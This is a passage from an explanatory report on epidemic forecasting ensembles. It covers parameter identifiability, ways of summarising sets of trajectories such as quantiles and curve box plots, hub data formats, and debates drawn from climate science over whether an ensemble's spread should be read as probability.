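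The reported share of infections, which Srivastava and Prasanna found so hard to estimate for COVID-19, causes both problems. Consider three SIR epidemics with $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ per day, each of which begins with 3 reported infections a day:

| Share reported | Population at risk | Infectious at start | Reports per day, day 14 | Reports per day, day 21 | Peak reports per day | Total infections |
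|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 49 | 195 | 4,150 (day 43) | 940,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 48 | 178 | 830 (day 35) | 940,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 200,000 | 20 | 49 | 195 | 4,150 (day 43) | 188,000 |

After two weeks, nobody could tell the first two epidemics apart, because a daily count near 50 varies by about 7 from chance alone. A week later they differ by 9%, which a modeller could easily attribute to a change in testing or a slightly lower β. The second epidemic then runs out of susceptible people, and its reported cases peak at a fifth of the first one's. An ensemble fitted on day 14 should therefore contain both curves.

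The first and third epidemics have identical case reports throughout, because the share of infections reported multiplied by the population at risk is 100,000 in both. No amount of case data can distinguish them, although one has five times as many infections as the other. *Fitting mechanistic epidemic models to data* describes the same trade-off and notes that it may not matter much if the quantity of interest, such as $R_0$, is still identifiable.

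It does affect $R_0$ if some people are immune at the start. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026), in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, consider an SIR model with a transmission rate β, a reported share $p$ and an immune share $\pi$. They prove that two parameter sets give the same curve of reported infections exactly when they agree on both

$$\frac{\beta}{p} \quad\text{and}\quad \beta(1-\pi),$$

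assuming the same recovery rate and the same number of reported infectious people at the start. Three unknowns with two constraints leave one free.

In the paper's influenza-like example, $\gamma$ is 1, so $\beta$ equals $R_0$. A population with $\beta = 1.9$, $p = 0.4$ and 30% immunity has the same reported curve as one with $\beta = 1.33$, $p = 0.28$ and no immunity. (The paper gives 1.14 and 0.24 for the second population, which satisfy the first condition but not the second.) The two populations would differ if a new strain escaped the old immunity, since $R_0$ would then be 1.9 in one and 1.33 in the other. Knowing any one of the three values from another source fixes the other two, so a survey of immunity would be enough to determine $\beta$ and $p$.

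A model can fit the observed data well and still leave unobserved quantities uncertain. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) studied a model in which some infected people never show symptoms. They calculated the combined parameter change that least affects the measured curves, then moved the parameters by 30% in that direction. With 86% of new infections asymptomatic, the curves for symptomatic and recovered people barely changed, but those for susceptible and asymptomatic people changed a lot.

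When a direction in parameter space is structurally unidentifiable, all parameter values along it fit the data equally well. In a Bayesian ensemble, the spread in that direction therefore comes from the prior, however long the data series is.

### Parameters that have to vary together

Even when the data cannot determine each parameter separately, they usually restrict which combinations are plausible. Roosa and Chowell (2019), in *Assessing parameter identifiability in compartmental dynamic models using a computational approach*, simulated 200 versions of an SEIR epidemic based on the 1918 influenza in San Francisco, each with different random noise, and fitted the model to each. The 95% range was 0.516 to 0.636 for β and 0.223 to 0.277 for γ, but only 2.286 to 2.317 for $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$, because fits with a high β also had a high γ.

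If a modeller draws β and γ independently from their published ranges, some runs will combine a high β with a low γ, which none of the fits did. If both distributions are roughly normal, about 95% of the draws will have an $R_0$ between 2.0 and 2.6, a range some 20 times wider than the fitted one. Many of the curves will not match the epidemic the estimates came from. To avoid this, the modeller can keep the values from each fit together, draw from the joint posterior, or refit the remaining parameters after each draw, as SIkJα does.

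(The precise estimate of $R_0$ depended on favourable conditions. Roosa and Chowell assumed that the population size was known and that the noise was purely random. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, found that $R_0$ and the final size are often poorly identified in the SIR model, and that the early growth rate and the timing and height of the peak are easier to learn. In Roosa and Chowell's own Ebola model, fitting five parameters at once gave values of $R_0$ from 0.68 to 2.82, so the fit could not even establish whether an outbreak would grow.)

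Modellers who draw parameters from separate distributions can still preserve some of the links between them. Zaplotnik and colleagues drew $R_0$ and the risk of infection within households, then calculated the risk outside households from these two. Gugole and colleagues drew $R_0$ and the length of the infectious period, then calculated the contact rate. They treated all their inputs as independent, though they acknowledge that fitting to data might link them. Their 95% ranges were 2.03 to 3.01 for $R_0$ and 3.24 to 7.14 days for the infectious period. In a plain SIR model, early infections double every 4.8 days with the lowest $R_0$ and longest infectious period in these ranges, and every 1.1 days with the highest $R_0$ and shortest period. A few weeks of case counts would rule out at least one of these growth rates.

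### Two uncertainty studies

The Dutch team wanted to know whether any exit strategy would keep intensive-care patients below capacity, which was 109 beds per million people. They called a strategy robust if the 95% quantile of the peak stayed below that number, and none of the four strategies met this standard. Contact tracing had the best chance of staying within capacity, close to 50%, but it was also more likely than two of the other strategies to produce a peak above 400.

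To find out which inputs mattered most, Gugole and colleagues calculated Sobol indices. For an input $X_i$ and an output $Y$, the first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

It is the share of the output's variance that comes from varying $X_i$ alone, averaged over the other inputs. Calculating it takes a separate set of $M(d+2)$ runs, where $M$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of inputs. The simplest strategy, which had two policy inputs and the random seed, took 10,000 runs.

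For contact tracing, about half of the variance came from how quickly tracers found infectious people. The probability of finding contacts before they became infectious mattered much less on its own. These shares depend on the chosen distributions as well as on the model. The experts' 95% range for the tracing rate ran from 0.05 to 1.11 per day, a factor of more than 20, and a narrower range would have reduced that rate's share of the variance. The team points out that the failure of all four strategies also depends on the distributions, because stricter measures would have shifted the inputs towards values that kept the peak within capacity. For instance, the peak under the strategy of flattening the curve generally exceeded capacity when uptake was below about 85%.

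Two of Gugole's co-authors also took part in a larger 2021 study of CovidSim, the individual-based model from Imperial College London that contributed to the UK government's decision in spring 2020 to suppress the epidemic. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of which play no role in COVID-19 runs. With advice from the model's developers, the team varied 60 parameters in exploratory runs and kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each of the 19 a uniform distribution, with limits from data or expert opinion.

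Running a full grid of values for 19 parameters was not feasible, so the team used an adaptive design, which starts with a single value for every parameter and adds values only where they change the output most. This took 3,000 runs for each of two policy scenarios. In both, the most influential parameters were the effect of social distancing on contacts, the delay before infected people isolated, and the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious). These three accounted for about half of the variance in total deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one.

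The team also measured how much the model amplifies uncertainty by dividing each quantity's standard deviation by its mean and comparing the average ratios for inputs and outputs. The average was 0.195 for the inputs. For predicted deaths, it was 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, so relative uncertainty grew about threefold and twofold, respectively. In the stricter scenario, a single run with the default values gave about 9,500 deaths after 800 days. The ensemble's mean was almost twice as high, and its upper tail reached five to six times the original published figure of 8,700.

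Even so, neither ensemble matched the recorded UK deaths well. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few deaths. The looser one came closer, but the epidemic took off too slowly in both. The original modellers had not claimed that their settings would match the coming months. Each scenario used fixed values for $R_0$ and for the intensive-care thresholds at which restrictions started and stopped. The team concluded that a modeller would have to tune such settings or include their uncertainty. Processes missing from the model may also have contributed to the mismatch.

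## Summarising a set of epidemic curves

Three hundred overlapping curves are hard to read, so forecasters reduce them to a few numbers per week. The usual method treats each week separately. The forecaster sorts the trajectories' values for that week, reads off the quantiles, and then joins the quantiles from all the weeks into a shaded band around a median line. The ensemble may contain no trajectory with the band's shape, even though the band looks like an epidemic curve with a margin of error.

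### Quantiles taken date by date

Suppose an outbreak will cause 5, 15, 40, 100, 200, 100, 40, 15 and 5 admissions in successive weeks, and the only unknown is when it starts. Five trajectories, each a week later than the one before, cover the possible dates. These are the five weeks in which one of them peaks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | 200 | 100 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
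| One week later | 100 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| Two weeks later | 40 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Three weeks later | 15 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Four weeks later | 5 | 15 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Median | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Band without highest and lowest | 15–100 | 40–100 | 40–100 | 40–100 | 15–100 |

The band never goes above 100, although every trajectory peaks at 200. It is still correct for each week on its own, because four of the five trajectories are at 100 or below in any week. A different trajectory is at 200 each time, so trimming the highest value every week removes all five peaks.

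The season total also can't be recovered from the band. Every trajectory adds up to 520 admissions, so the total has no uncertainty, but summing the band's lower and upper weekly limits over the season gives a range of 160 to 620.

*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a fictional island, Transmithaca, whose million inhabitants know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. The island's epidemiologists simulate outbreaks that differ only in their starting dates and publish quantiles for each date. The islanders then prepare for 2,000 to 3,000 infected people at the peak, although the peak is above 4,000 in every simulation.

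The top of the band, which is the 75% quantile in each week, usually doesn't follow any single curve, because the curves cross. Curves with different transmission rates usually cross because a faster epidemic peaks earlier and is already declining while a slower one is still growing. If the curves never crossed, the curve at the 75% quantile in one week would be there in every week, and the top of the band would follow it.

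Juul and colleagues checked three ensembles from their work on Denmark's official COVID-19 forecasts. The one they plot has 500 trajectories of daily hospital admissions from 5 May to 1 October 2020, under the worst-case assumption that Danes would stop social distancing. They compared each trajectory's peak with the 75% quantile for the same day. If the trajectories never crossed, 25% of the peaks would be above the quantile. Instead, 67% were above it in the worst case, 54% under moderate assumptions and 38% in the best case. These figures don't measure how far above the quantile the peaks were, and they come from one model of one country. But they show that the effect occurs in ensembles a government used, as well as in the example of the invented island.

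### Ranking whole curves

One alternative is the curve box plot. The forecaster ranks entire curves from most to least central, keeps the most central half, and shades their envelope, the area between the lowest and highest kept curves on each date. The result depends on how the forecaster defines "central", and Juul and colleagues propose several rankings.

In the all-or-nothing ranking, a computer picks some curves at random, for instance 50 out of 500, and works out their envelope. Every curve in the ensemble that lies entirely inside the envelope gets a point. After 100 rounds, the curves with the most points are the most central.

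A weighted ranking instead gives a curve points for each date it is inside the envelope. Later dates can earn fewer points if the forecaster trusts near-term predictions more. In one Danish plot, the points halve every seven days.

A small example shows how these rankings differ. Five trajectories all start from 100 admissions this week. With so few curves, we can draw two at a time and go through all ten possible pairs instead of sampling at random:

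| Curve | Next week | Week after | Points, all-or-nothing | Points, date by date | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 200 | 4 | 11 | 200 |
| B | 140 | 160 | 6 | 15 | 160 |
| C | 120 | 130 | 7 | 14 | 130 |
| D | 110 | 90 | 4 | 8 | 110 |
| E | 170 | 145 | 4 | 12 | 170 |

Each curve gets four points automatically, from the four pairs that include it. Curve E gets no more points under the all-or-nothing rule, because it is the highest curve next week, even though it has the middle value the week after. Counting date by date moves it up to third place. If the points for the later week count half, E falls behind A again, with 8 points to A's 9.

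Forecasters who care mostly about the peak can rank the curves by peak height and treat the curve with the median peak as the most central. Curve B is the most central here, and the three most central curves have peaks between 130 and 170.

Curve box plots also have weaknesses. The all-or-nothing method cannot rank the five identical outbreaks from the first table. Each outbreak has the highest value in its own peak week, so an envelope contains its whole curve only if that curve was among those drawn, and its points depend on chance. The shaded area would still reach 200, whichever curves it included. However, the envelope of all five stays at 200 for five weeks, which a reader could mistake for a long plateau, although no outbreak is at 200 for more than one week. Juul and colleagues also mark the peaks as dots on their plots, which helps readers avoid this mistake. They do not recommend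 one ranking over the others, and they call for a thorough comparison.

### Counting the curves that meet a condition

A hospital manager may need to know only how likely a long surge is, for example if the hospitals can cope with 300 new patients a day for a short time but not for 20 days. To estimate this, the forecaster counts the trajectories that have at least 300 admissions a day for 20 or more consecutive days. If half of the trajectories do and all are equally likely, the estimated probability is 50%.

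Repeating the count for many thresholds and durations gives a heat map. In the Danish worst-case ensemble, the chance of having at least 200 new patients on any single day was below 50%, and the chance of having at least 400 a day for 40 consecutive days was below 1%.

Date-by-date quantiles are not enough to answer questions like this. Suppose admissions have a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold in each of the next two weeks. The chance that they exceed it in both weeks could be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on how many trajectories exceed it both times. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), which compares output formats for general-purpose forecasting models, lists threshold crossings, the length of time above a threshold and cumulative totals among the quantities that need whole paths. A forecaster with only quantiles must add a copula, which is an assumed formula for how values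 on different dates vary together.

The best summary therefore depends on the decision:

| Decision | Summary of the trajectories |
|---|---|
| How many nurses to schedule for one particular week | Quantiles for that week |
| How many beds to have ready for the worst week | Quantiles of the peak heights |
| When to postpone planned operations | Share of trajectories that peak in each week |
| Whether staff can cope with a long surge | Share with enough consecutive days above a threshold |
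| How many courses of an antiviral drug to buy | Quantiles of the season totals |

A curve box plot is most useful for showing the general course of the epidemic to people who have no single decision in mind.

### What the hubs collect

Most hubs first collected a set of quantiles, typically 23, for each date. Several now collect trajectories, but scenario hubs have adopted them much more than forecasting hubs have.

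The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which made projections for up to a year ahead, switched from collecting quantiles to collecting trajectories in mid-2022. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, study a round from that summer, in which each team could submit up to 100 trajectories per target. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control wanted to know the number, timing and size of peaks, and the cumulative totals. The researchers could find the peaks in each trajectory and add up its weekly values, but they could not get meaningful estimates of these quantities from quantiles of the same results. Of the 5,920 trajectories for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, 10% had a higher total than the preceding year.

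Pooling all the trajectories put the upper end of the 98% interval for cases in Spain at an average of 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people, while taking the median of the models' quantiles put it at only 173. This difference comes from how the models were combined, not from using trajectories instead of quantiles, because averaging the models' probabilities, which needs only quantiles, gave almost the same result as pooling the trajectories.

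Quantiles also have practical advantages, according to Sherratt and colleagues, because the files are small and teams can take part with methods that produce quantiles without simulating trajectories. The central estimates hardly differed between the formats, so quantiles may be good enough for following an epidemic over the next few weeks.

In the US, the first round of scenario projections for RSV, a respiratory virus, required 100 trajectories and made quantiles optional. FluSight, the influenza forecasting programme of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), still used quantiles as its main format in the 2025–26 season, according to the CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*. As a pilot, it also let teams add exactly 100 trajectories for each location, covering the current week and the next three.

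FluSight also asked teams separately for the probability that each week would be the peak and for quantiles of the peak's size. A hub can therefore learn about peaks without collecting trajectories, but only if it requests these forecasts before the teams submit. Collecting trajectories lets an analyst answer questions that arise months later.

The CDC told teams not to create trajectories by drawing from their weekly quantiles. If a team draws each week's value independently, each value is unrelated to the next, and the 100 jagged lines contain no more information than the quantiles did. FluSight uses a set of shared data standards called the hubverse. Hubverse's *Sample output type* describes a format in which values with the same sample ID belong to the same trajectory, and a hub can reject files in which the weeks do not share IDs. A shared ID does not prove that the values came from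 one simulation, but the CDC also asked teams to explain how they had constructed their trajectories.

Storage is one obstacle to collecting more trajectories. For each date and place, 100 trajectories take up more than four times as many rows as 23 quantiles. In *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025) counted 626 million rows from 28 models in the US COVID-19 scenario hub, compared with 14 million from 70 models in FluSight. Trajectories explain only part of the difference, because scenario hubs also cover longer periods and several scenarios. Hubverse hubs must currently keep their data in a repository such as GitHub, which limits file sizes. The developers plan cloud-based hubs that could accept more trajectories.

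The formats also differ in how they are scored. By default, hubverse's *transform_sample_model_out*, a function that prepares trajectories for scoring, treats every date as a separate forecast. The analyst has to request joint scoring, which evaluates each trajectory as a whole. Under the default, a team with accurate weekly values but unrealistic curves would not be penalised for the curves.

### Weights

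All of these summaries depend on how much each trajectory counts. If trajectory $i$ has weight $w_i$, the estimated probability of an event is the total weight of the trajectories in which it happens, divided by the total weight of all of them:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{event}} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

In the GLUE example, one of the three remaining curves reached 471 admissions in four weeks and the other two stayed below 400. For a hospital with room for 400, the estimated chance of running out of room is 33% with equal weights, but 13% or 4% with the two sets of GLUE weights. The curves are the same in all three cases, so the weighted share of curves above 400 is a probability only if the weights are themselves probabilities.

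In the all-or-nothing ranking, curves can be weighted by how well they fit past data, so that a better-fitting curve earns more points each time it lies inside an envelope. But Juul and colleagues draw the curves that form each envelope with equal probability, so a curve that fits badly influences the envelope's shape as much as one that fits well. Date-by-date quantiles can use the same weights.

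Weights can also arise by accident. One team in the European study submitted 96 trajectories while the others submitted 100, so its model had slightly less influence on the pooled result. Similarly, in a single-model ensemble, if the modeller's grid has more low values of a parameter than high ones, the low values get more weight.

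## What the spread of trajectories can mean

Suppose the hospitals in the four-trajectory example have room for 350 influenza admissions a week. Four weeks ahead, two of the curves are above that number (377 and 386) and two are below it (280 and 306). One forecaster might read this as a 50% chance of running out of room. Another might conclude only that the forecast depends on how the modeller fitted the growth rate. A third might say that 280 and 386 are both possible but refuse to give odds. A fourth might first want to know how far off such forecasts were in earlier seasons. Climate scientists and philosophers have argued over these readings since the 2000s, and much of what they say applies to epidemics.

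### A probability distribution

The forecaster who says 50% treats the curves as a probability distribution. Write $M$ for the model, $\theta_i$ for the settings behind curve $i$, and $w_i$ for its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The probability that admissions $Y$ exceed a capacity $c$ is then

$$P(Y>c \mid M)=\sum_i w_i\,P(Y>c\mid \theta_i, M)$$

The weighted share of curves that show an outcome equals the probability of that outcome if the model's equations are correct, each curve's weight is the probability that its settings are correct, and the real count will exactly follow the curve that the correct settings produce.

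The best defence of this reading is that the formula is a theorem, so anyone who accepts the weights and the model has to accept the result. A forecaster can also publish these conditions next to the number. The UK's official climate projections of 2018 include probability distributions that are conditional in this way. UK Climate Projections (2019), a set of slides about them, lists as a limitation that they depend on modelling inputs and methodological assumptions.

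The main objection is that a hospital manager has to plan for the real epidemic, which does not follow the model's equations. Rougier and Crucifix (2012), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, strongly criticize scientists who give probabilities "assuming that the simulator is correct", an assumption they consider absurd.

Probabilities are also harder to interpret for fitting choices. A forecaster can sensibly say that μ, the fraction of infections that lead to an admission, is probably near 1/100, because μ has a true value. The weight on recent data, α, has none, so a probability for α = 0.9 could only mean something like "the chance that this setting will forecast best". The lag λ is somewhere in between. *Random Forest of Epidemiological Models for Influenza Forecasting* justifies it by assuming that future transmission rates may resemble last week's as well as this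 week's, and a forecaster could at least assign a probability to that.

### An even grid is an unstated prior

The same paper presents its method as making no assumptions about how the parameters are distributed. Its random forest learns from past seasons how to combine the 30 trajectories, but the paper also uses their plain average as a comparison. That average gives each value of α a weight of 1/5, each value of μ a weight of 1/3 and each lag a weight of 1/2. If someone reads the trajectories as a distribution, those weights are a prior, whether or not the modeller intended them as one.

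The four-trajectory example shows how much this can matter. Its curves used α = 1 and α = 0.5, each with current and with week-old rates. Suppose the modeller decides to look at α more closely and adds 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9:

| Ensemble | Forecasts four weeks ahead | Median | Share above 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four curves | 280, 306, 377, 386 | 342 | 50% |
| Three new α, current rates only | 280, 286, 295, 302, 306, 377, 386 | 302 | 29% |
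| Three new α, week-old rates only | 280, 306, 377, 379, 381, 384, 386 | 379 | 71% |
| Three new α, both kinds of rate | All ten curves | 342 | 50% |

Adding the three extra curves moves the median from 342 to 302 with no new data. These curves nearly repeat forecasts the model already gave with current rates, but they raise the total weight on current rates from 1/2 to 5/7. The full grid of ten curves returns the median to 342 because it gives each kind of rate a weight of 1/2 again. This equal weighting is also a prior, and nothing in the data supports it over 5/7.

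Whether settings are evenly spaced also depends on the scale used to measure them. *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a climate-model parameter for how fast ice falls through clouds. A modeller could instead use its inverse, the time that ice stays in a cloud, without changing any individual simulation. But sampling evenly across fall speeds gives completely different results from sampling evenly across times.

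The recovery rate γ in the SIR model has the same problem. If β = 0.3 and γ can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 per day, the average illness lasts between 6.7 and 20 days and $R_0$ is between 2 and 6. The chance that $R_0$ exceeds 4 is 25% if every value of γ is equally likely, but 50% if every average length of illness is equally likely. Two modellers who both say they have no opinion about the recovery rate within its range could therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of two.

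In SIkJα, the three values of μ (1/50, 1/100 and 1/200) are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The middle value would be 1/80 if they were evenly spaced in μ, and 1/125 if they were evenly spaced in 1/μ. For COVID-19, Srivastava took a low, a central and a high value for the share of infections reported. If the low and high values are the ends of a normal distribution's 95% interval, weighting all three equally makes the standard deviation 1.6 times what the survey implied.

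*Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) discusses how such prior assumptions affect estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A forecaster can't avoid these assumptions by running more curves, because a thousand curves on an even grid would only show more precisely what that grid implies.

### The noise that smooth curves leave out

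Counting curves also treats $P(Y>c\mid \theta_i, M)$ as either 0 or 1, as if admissions were bound to follow the curve exactly. But least squares estimates the average count to expect given the recent past. Each SIkJα trajectory is therefore a series of expected values, and the actual count will land above or below it even if the model and its settings are perfect. The variance of the count has two parts:

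$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid\theta]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)\big]$$

The variance of the predicted counts is the sum of the variance between the curves and the average variance of the counts around each curve. The spread of the trajectories measures only the first.

In the example, the forecasts for next week are 188, 193, 203 and 204, with a standard deviation of about 7. If admissions vary around each curve according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts, this noise has a standard deviation of about 14, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. Combining the noise with the spread of the curves gives a standard deviation of about 16, more than twice that of the curves alone.

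To include the noise in an interval, the forecaster draws many random counts around each curve and takes the quantiles of the pooled draws. The 80% interval is then about 177 to 217 admissions, although the four curves range only from 188 to 204. Using that range as the forecast would be badly overconfident, because even if one of the curves were exactly right, and each were equally likely to be the right one, it would contain the actual count only about 41% of the time.

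Poisson noise matters much less four weeks ahead, when the curves have a standard deviation of 45 and the noise raises the total only to 49. Leaving out the noise harms short forecasts and forecasts for small states most. In a small state, a forecast of 10 admissions has a Poisson standard deviation of about 3.

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, because infections cluster in households and nursing homes and hospitals send some reports late. A forecaster could estimate the extra variation from the gaps between past counts and the fitted curve. This estimate would be too low in the COVID-19 version of SIkJα, because the program smooths the data before fitting. Srivastava's *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections* describes one version that replaced any daily count above four times the recent median with an interpolated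 value, then took a moving average. Drawing noise around a fixed curve also misses the effect of chance on transmission itself. If a few extra people catch influenza this week, they will infect others next week, and the whole curve will shift.

### A sensitivity analysis

A modeller who makes no claim about probabilities can still use the spread to find out what the forecast depends on. In the example, the choice between current and week-old rates changes the four-week forecast by at least 71 admissions, while the choice of α changes it by at most 26. The modeller should therefore find out whether last week's slowdown was real, perhaps by asking hospitals about late reports, before working on α.

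This reading requires only that the modeller report which settings changed and over what ranges, and that the ranges be comparable, since any setting looks important if it varies enough. The results are then true of the model. Duplicate curves do no harm, because this reading does not involve counting curves.

For the same reason, the results reveal little about the epidemic. If every combination of settings had forecast 300 admissions, that forecast could still have been wrong by 200. A sensitivity analysis also covers only the choices the modeller thought to vary. In *Evaluation of new scientific information on Phyllosticta citricarpa*, the European plant health panel compared its infection model for citrus black spot with another team's. The two models used very similar equations and parameter values, but their outputs were not significantly correlated. They differed in their weather data,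 in when they started counting towards the spore season and in how they estimated the release of spores. Varying the parameters of either model alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

### A set of possibilities

Stainforth and colleagues think that a single-model climate ensemble shows what might happen but not how likely it is. They describe an experiment with 408 versions of one climate model, each with different parameter values. When carbon dioxide doubled, the change in winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from −28% to +20%. They consider only the minimum and maximum meaningful, and see no reason to connect the shape of a histogram of the results with real probabilities. That shape depends on which values the modellers chose, and many parameter changes have little effect, so results may cluster near those of the unmodified model.

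They call the range a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty", because nobody has tried all the plausible settings and further runs should widen it. The influenza example fits this description, because its range is clearly too narrow. The range is 280 to 386 admissions in all four ensembles in the table, so the duplicates that moved the median did not affect it, but growth at last week's rate of 10% would lead to only 242.

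Stainforth and colleagues also reject the usual remedy of giving more weight to the models that best match past data. If one model misses the observations by five standard errors and another by seven, the first gets far more weight, but neither is realistic. They conclude that all current climate models should get a weight of practically zero.

The Met Office, the UK's weather service, follows a similar policy for part of its output. Its 2018 projections include probability distributions and 28 separate simulations of the global climate, 15 of them from one model with varied parameters. The Met Office's *Global Projections* page describes the simulations as "plausible future climate outcomes", and its *UKCP18 Overview report* states that the global and regional runs are not meant for deriving a probability distribution.

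The philosopher Gregor Betz wants to avoid choosing between two simple rules for deciding which outcomes are possible. Under modal inductivism, an outcome counts as possible only once somebody has shown that it could happen. This would exclude too much, and a model with false assumptions may not even show that an outcome could happen. Under modal falsificationism, every outcome counts as possible until somebody rules it out, which for influenza admissions next month would include almost any number. Betz distinguishes several kinds of possibility and suggests that in some fields simulations may be most useful for thinking up outcomes that nobody had considered. History matching, which keeps every input that the data have not excluded, is close to modal falsificationism, but it is limited to outcomes that its model can produce.

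The most thorough criticism comes from Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, who points out that a model with false assumptions can still be informative. Astronomers who treat planets as single points calculate their velocities correctly, even though the same assumption gets their densities very wrong. If a model has a good record, a forecaster who reports only possibilities leaves out knowledge about which outcomes are more likely.

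Dethier also argues that a set of runs without probabilities is a poor guide to extremes. Even if the runs were independent draws from the true distribution, a forecaster would need 14 for a 50% chance of including one from the most extreme 5%. Thirty would raise the chance to 79%, but 30 curves from one model are far from independent. A forecaster who works with probabilities can widen a distribution that has proved too narrow, but one with only a list of possibilities cannot. Dethier accepts that scientists may sometimes want to publish only possibilities, but suggests that they make this simplification at the end of the calculation, as they would with rounding.

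### Why a stated prior may still be better

A manager who hears that admissions could be 280, 386 or perhaps some other number still has to decide whether to open an extra ward. Suppose the ward costs $20,000 and would prevent a loss of $100,000 if admissions exceed 350. Opening it is worthwhile on average if the chance of exceeding 350 is above 20%. The three priors in the table put that chance at 29%, 50% and 71%, so the manager can open the ward without settling which prior is right. If the ward cost $40,000, the threshold would be 40% and the decision would depend on which prior is right. The manager could then ask the forecaster how likely it is that last week's slowdown was a reporting error.

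The main Bayesian reply to the sceptics is that anyone who decides about the ward is acting as if the chance were above or below the threshold, so it is better to state the probability and let others criticise it. Rougier and Crucifix say that policymakers need a scientist's total uncertainty, including uncertainty about whatever the model leaves out. They define a probability as a personal judgement. If you say 50%, you should be willing to pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. On this view, the histogram of model runs is evidence the scientist considers, and the scientist's own probability distribution should usually be wider than the histogram.

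Forecasters can also update a stated prior as data arrive. If there are 181 admissions next week, as 10% growth would give, Bayes' rule with Poisson noise lowers the combined weight of the two curves with week-old rates from 50% to about 26%. If forecasters still disagree about the prior, they can report the range of probabilities, here 29% to 71%, or use one of several rules for combining distributions.

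Rougier and Crucifix would also like modellers to design their ensembles to explore uncertainty. They estimate that even a modest design in climate science would take about 120,000 simulated years, or roughly a century of computing at one research centre. SIkJα can run 300 sub-scenarios in about two hours, so an epidemic forecaster can reasonably be expected to try more than one prior.

The philosopher Wendy Parker takes a middle position in *Whose Probabilities?* (2010). She accepts probabilities from ensembles if, roughly, somebody actually holds them as beliefs (ownership), there are good reasons for them (justification), and they don't depend too much on arbitrary choices (robustness). The share of curves above 350 in the example isn't robust, since it ranges from 29% to 71% across grids that all look reasonable. Ownership is also doubtful for SIkJα, because an automated script produces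 the weekly forecasts and nobody reviews them before submission. Srivastava admits that looking at the results every week would have revealed the wrong assumption about hospital lags sooner.

Some philosophers object that personal judgement lets social values into the forecast. Eric Winsberg claims that social values unavoidably influence any probability that comes from a climate model. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker says she thinks he exaggerates their influence, though her objections do not wholly defeat his conclusion. Leaving the prior unstated does not prevent this influence and makes it harder to find.

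### Raw material for a calibrated forecast

Weather forecasters can largely avoid this debate because they can check their forecasts against new observations every day. Stainforth and colleagues accept that an archive of such comparisons can turn an ensemble from imperfect models into useful probabilities. They object to climate probabilities because no such archive exists. The future climate will be unlike anything on record, and modellers replace each model long before anyone can check its forecasts for the end of the century.

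Like a weather forecast, a four-week influenza forecast can be checked against past outcomes. Suppose that in past seasons the actual count was less than 0.7 times the ensemble's median in 10% of cases, and more than 1.5 times the median in another 10%. The forecaster multiplies the current median of 342 by these ratios and gets an 80% interval of 239 to 513. This interval reflects observation noise and past errors in the equations, because both contributed to the past misses. The method also reduces the harm from an arbitrary grid of settings, because the ratios are recalculated for each ensemble. A forecaster who preferred the seven-curve ensemble, with its median of 302, would rerun it on past data, and the ratios would be higher if its past medians had been too low.

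This method does not use the spread between the curves. The spread could still be useful if wide spreads have tended to come before large errors, which only past forecasts can show. In *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025) match recent data to a library of simulated curves and likewise do not treat the spread of those curves as uncertainty.

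The method works only if future errors resemble past ones, so the forecaster must decide which past seasons are relevant. The influenza random forest excludes 2020–21, when COVID-19 precautions reduced influenza hospital admissions to a record low. That seems reasonable for predicting a normal season, but it removes the best evidence of how wrong the model can be in an abnormal one.

During COVID-19, SIkJα's case forecasts were about as accurate as those of the hub's multi-model ensemble until the end of 2021, but they did poorly just before and during the rise of the Omicron variant. Srivastava reports that the model often predicted correctly that a surge was coming but overestimated its size. An interval calibrated on the calmer months would have been too narrow during the Omicron surge, when hospitals most needed it.

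Scenario projections are even harder to calibrate, because their assumptions may never come true. Modelers who make them, much like climate scientists, have to choose between defending a prior and listing possibilities.

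## How well the spread matches actual forecast errors

A FluSight team makes several thousand forecasts in a season, enough to check whether an ensemble's spread is about as large as its errors.

### Coverage, ranks and squared errors

Coverage is the simplest test, and checking it at several levels is more informative. If the 50% intervals cover 50% of observations but the 95% intervals cover only 80%, the forecasts are probably fine in ordinary weeks and badly wrong in unusual ones. If both cover far too few observations, the forecaster is overconfident most of the time.

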